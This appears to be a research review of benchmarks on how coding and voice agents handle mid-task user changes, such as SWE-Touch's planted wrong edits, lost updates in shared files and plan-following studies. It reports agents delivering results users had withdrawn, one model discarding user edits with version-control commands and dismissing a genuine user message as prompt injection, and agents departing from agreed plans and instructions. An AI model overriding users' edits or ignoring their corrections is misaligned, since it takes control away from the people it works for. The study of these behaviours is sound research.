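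*Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests how five voice agents respond when users change their requests while the agents' tools are still running. The agents delivered all the required results in 80% of cases when the user changed nothing. This fell to 74% when the user withdrew a task, 68% when they changed the order of priority and 59% when they added a task, though an added task also gives the agent more to deliver. Realtime 1.5 followed 90–100% of the changes. GPT Live followed only 40% of the withdrawals and often reported results that the user had said they didn't want.

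## SWE-Touch and edits made to shared files

An agent can overwrite a correction in a shared file without knowing that anyone made it.

### How a correction gets lost

Programmers call this the lost-update problem. Two writers read the same file, both change it, and the one who saves last overwrites the other's change. In the library example, this could happen within four minutes.

| Time | What happens | Column named in the plan | Step 2 |
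| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | The agent reads the plan and starts merging the spreadsheets | total | open |
| 10:02 | The person corrects the column and saves the plan | gate | open |
| 10:04 | The agent ticks off step 2 in its own copy and saves the whole file | total | done |

The agent gets no error message, and the person believes the plan now names the right column. The person can also overwrite the agent's edits. If the person opened the plan before the agent ticked off the email and saved their copy afterwards, the tick would disappear, and the agent might email the managers again.

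Pausing the agent doesn't prevent the loss, because the agent still has its old copy when it resumes.

The simplest remedy is for the agent to reread the file just before writing to it and change only the necessary lines. Someone could still save a change between the read and the write, which a version check would catch. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system for several agents working on the same files. Each file has a version number that goes up with every change, and an agent must state which version it expects when it writes. At 10:04, the library agent would state version 1 when the file was already at version 2, so STORM would reject the write and return the current text with the differences marked.

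STORM also checks the other files the agent has read, so an agent that tried to edit the library page would learn if the plan had changed since the agent read it. But the check covers edits made with STORM's file editor, so a script that merges the spreadsheets from the shell would presumably bypass it.

Another option is a lock, which lets only one writer use a file at a time. For groups of agents, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locks where a wasted model call is worse than a missed chance to collaborate. *CoAgent* (2026) argues instead that making agents wait or abandon their work wastes long model calls, so it repairs conflicts. A lock works badly between a person and an agent, because an agent that locked the plan while it worked would prevent the person from editing it just when they had something to correct.

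Software can also merge the two sets of changes. *AgentRoom* (2026) treats each change as an insertion or deletion at one place in the text, so every copy of the file ends up the same regardless of the order in which the changes arrive. In the library case, the merged plan would keep both changes, naming the column "gate" and marking step 2 as done, but it would be false because the agent merged the wrong column.

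### How often people change the agent's files

Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Touch* that users changed the project's files in 59.0% of the sessions in the SWE-chat dataset. They take this as evidence that editing files is an important way for people to interact with agents, alongside messages.

The 59% figure is weaker evidence about corrections than it seems. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts its nearly 18,000 sessions by who wrote the code that the user saved to the project's history. The user wrote all of it in 25.0% of sessions, and both the user and the agent contributed in 33.9%. Those two groups add up to almost exactly 59%, so in about two fifths of the sessions with user changes, the agent contributed no code and may only have answered questions. These figures also don't show whether anyone edited a file while the agent was running.

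Users seem to correct the agent's code by hand fairly rarely. The published breakdown implies that they rewrote about 3% of the agent's code themselves and left out another 30%. They objected to the agent's work by message in 45.7% of turns. All the users were open-source developers who had volunteered to share their sessions, so other users may behave differently.

### How SWE-Touch makes a wrong edit

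SWE-Touch tests what an agent does when the user's edit is wrong. The main test uses 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, the set that Patel and colleagues used for PAUSE. The researchers prepared each task in four steps.

1. Three models try to fix the bug on their own. The software picks out the lines that they all edited or, failing that, all read.
2. A separate agent, running on GPT 5.5, writes a small edit near those lines. The edit has to look like the work of a confident developer with a mistaken idea about the code. It averages seven changed lines.
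3. The software runs the project's tests. They have to fail with the edit alone, pass with the correct repair alone, and fail with both together.
4. When the agent under test first reads or changes the relevant lines, the software applies the edit, and GPT-4o writes a message from the user about it. This can happen up to three times in a run, with the same edit.

The third step ensures that the known repair fails unless the agent also deals with the edit. The edit passed all three checks in 150 tasks. In another 42, the correct repair no longer fitted the edited code. In the remaining eight, the researchers had no suitable edit, so the agent received only a message.

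The simulated user sincerely believes the edit is correct. Over three messages, the user asks the agent to build on the edit, then says they have already checked the code, and finally insists that the agent stop rewriting it. The user's demands therefore conflict with the bug report. The agent is scored only against the bug report, so it gets no credit for explaining the conflict to the user.

One task concerns Django, a framework for building websites. A function that renames a record saves the new name to the default database even when a different one is selected. The correct repair adds the selected database to the line that saves the name. The user's edit, a few lines higher, makes the function stop early for any record outside the default database. GLM 5.1 added the correct repair but changed nothing else, so the function never reached the repaired line for those records. The model had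 solved the same task without the user's edit.

### Results for nine models

Each model attempted the 200 tasks three times alone and three times with the user's edits.

| Model | Success alone | With wrong edits | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 |
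| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 |

The average loss was 7.7 points. The two best models lost the least, but among the others, a model's success rate without user interference did not reliably predict how much it would lose. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max scored almost the same without interference, but M2.7 lost nearly three times as many points with it. As in the PAUSE experiments, a model may have memorized the published repair, which would help it override a wrong edit. It would not have this advantage with a library's private spreadsheets.

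Tan and colleagues also published the majority result of the three runs for each model and task. With the edits, 215 of 1,356 successes (16%) became failures and 71 of 444 failures (16%) became successes. The edits were designed to do harm, so most of those 71 successes are probably due to chance, though an edit may occasionally have shown an agent where to look. This is another reason to compare any recovery rate with runs in which the agent simply tries again.

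SWE-Touch also tests longer tasks, 25 each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. The correct repairs average 361 changed lines on SWE-Bench Pro and 730 on DeepSWE, compared with 13 in the main test. The software made three different edits during each run, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's usual run length. Scores fell by an average of 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE average is low partly because three of the models solved almost nothing there even without the edits, so their scores could barely fall. Opus and GPT 5.5 lost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro but lost 10 and 8 points on DeepSWE. Each model ran the 25 tasks twice, so those losses amount to five and four runs out of 50, too few to conclude that strong models cope worse on long tasks.

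### What the agents did with the user's code

In 526 runs of the main test, an agent failed a task that it had solved alone. GPT 5.5 classified the cause of each failure twice, and a third time if the first two answers differed.

- In 63.3%, the user's wrong code was still active at the end.
- In 13.9%, the agent replaced it with something else that was wrong.
- In 11.6%, the agent corrected one part of the code but not the parts connected to it.
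- In 5.5%, the agent went wrong somewhere else in the code.

The rest had other or unclear causes. DeepSeek V4 Pro and both MiniMax models left the user's code active in more than 70% of their failures. Opus did so in 17.2% of its failures and more often wrote a wrong replacement. It also tended to discard the user's edit with version-control commands and rewrite that part of the code, after which the software often couldn't reapply the edit. Opus therefore faced fewer edits than the other models, which may partly explain why its loss was so small.

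In a sample of 90 runs, agents acted against the user's last edit in 64 but still failed in 18 of those. The number of tests an agent ran made no clear difference, since the median was one in both successful and failed runs.

In one of its failures, Opus dismissed the user's messages as a prompt injection (instructions an attacker plants in text the agent reads). The messages seem to have arrived with the output of a command, and how a correction arrives can evidently affect whether the agent treats it as genuine. Opus ignored the messages and wrote the correct repair, but it never removed the code that came with them, so the finished file contained three copies of the user's edit.

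### Silent edits and helpful edits

In a smaller test with four models and one run of each task, Tan and colleagues separated the edit from the message. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Message only | Edit only | Edit and message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
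| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

On average, silent edits lowered scores by 4.3 points and announced ones by 4.6, so announcing an edit hardly mattered. Tan and colleagues conclude that most models don't reliably use the message to find the conflict. But the message also presented the edit as correct, so it may have both helped agents notice the code and discouraged them from changing it. A neutral notice, such as "I changed these lines, please check them", might work better, but Tan and colleagues didn't test one.

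SWE-Touch also tested helpful edits, each a small step towards the correct repair that wasn't enough to pass the tests. Across seven models, these edits lowered the success rate by an average of 0.1 points. This is good evidence that an outside change to the code doesn't disrupt agents by itself. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping to rescue a run, but the edits had little chance to help, because the software applied each one only after the agent had changed the same part of the code, and the agents could solve most of the tasks anyway. Success rates on the tasks that agents failed without the edits would be more informative.

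SWE-Touch therefore measures whether an agent can reconcile a conflict and check the result, not whether a user's edit can rescue a failing task. An agent that kept every user edit would do badly on it, even though that habit would help a user whose corrections were right. An agent that throws out unfamiliar changes would do better, but it would also lose correct edits. Opus would be the most interesting model to test with helpful edits because it overruled the harmful ones so readily, but it wasn't among the seven models tested that way.

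### Whether agents notice that a file has changed

Liu and colleagues' experiment on stale context comes closer to a silent but correct edit. They put a false sentence in a file, let the agent read it, and then restored the true sentence. The agent had to answer a question that depended on that sentence. Three models answered 40 questions each under several conditions.

| What the agent received after the change | Correct answers |
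| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 59 of 120 |
| An alert that the file had changed | 80 of 120 |
| The old and new text, which it had to view before answering | 105 of 120 |
| The new text in place of the old in its context, or an order to read the file again | 120 of 120 |

The models also answered all 120 questions correctly when the file was accurate from the start, so the outdated text caused the errors, not the difficulty of the questions.

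With GLM 5.2, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after the alert, but in only 6 of the 22 where it didn't. In 14 of those 22 cases, the alert didn't arrive until the agent was about to answer. This supports telling the agent to reread a changed plan, rather than only telling it that the plan has changed.

These were simple questions, and the agent hadn't based any work on the false sentence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their software doesn't revise plans or decisions that an agent has based on outdated text.

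### Whether agents follow the plan they are given

An agent may not follow a corrected plan even after reading it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent on four older models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3. (Shuyang Liu led this study, and Yingying Liu led the one on stale context.) The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. The researchers then removed, added or reordered steps.

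The agents only partly followed these changes. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a coding model, still did it in some runs. When the plan put that step after the repair, Devstral-small often kept to the old order. A person who deletes a step from a plan file therefore can't count on the agent to skip it. If the library's page mustn't go out yet, it would be safer to write "do not send the email" than to delete the last step.

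Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. A plan with a missing step generally led to worse results than no plan. For DeepSeek-R1, this was partly because the shortened plan somehow led it to write tool requests that the software couldn't read. This happened in 349 tasks when the plan left out the reproduction step.

Agents also depart from plans they wrote themselves. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues had three models write a plan and then carry out the task in an ordinary agent loop. The agents completed all the steps in the planned order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. They followed long plans much less often. On one set of web tasks, Qwen3.6 kept to 66% of its shortest plans and 5% of those with more than ten steps. This measure is strict, because an agent that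 sensibly skips an unnecessary step counts as having broken the plan.

Software that enforces the plan avoids this problem. When Oota and colleagues used programs to control the order of the steps, the success rate rose from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified and from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, the household simulation. Part of the ALFWorld gain probably comes from extra attempts, since the best program there carries out several plans and keeps the best result. ResearStudio's Executor works through TODO.md similarly to one of these programs.

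Agents also follow standing instructions inconsistently in real projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from files that developers write for coding agents against the changes those agents made. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but the agents always followed some instructions and never followed others. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studied users' reports of agents going wrong, and 11.5% of them described an agent departing from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user.

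In all of these studies, the plan or instruction was in place before the work began. No known experiment has tested whether an agent follows a plan file that somebody corrects partway through a run. SWE-Touch already has most of the software for one, since it can change a file at a chosen moment, with or without a message. Researchers could use it to correct the plans in failing runs and compare those runs with unedited copies, the same comparison that would settle the Freon-12 case.
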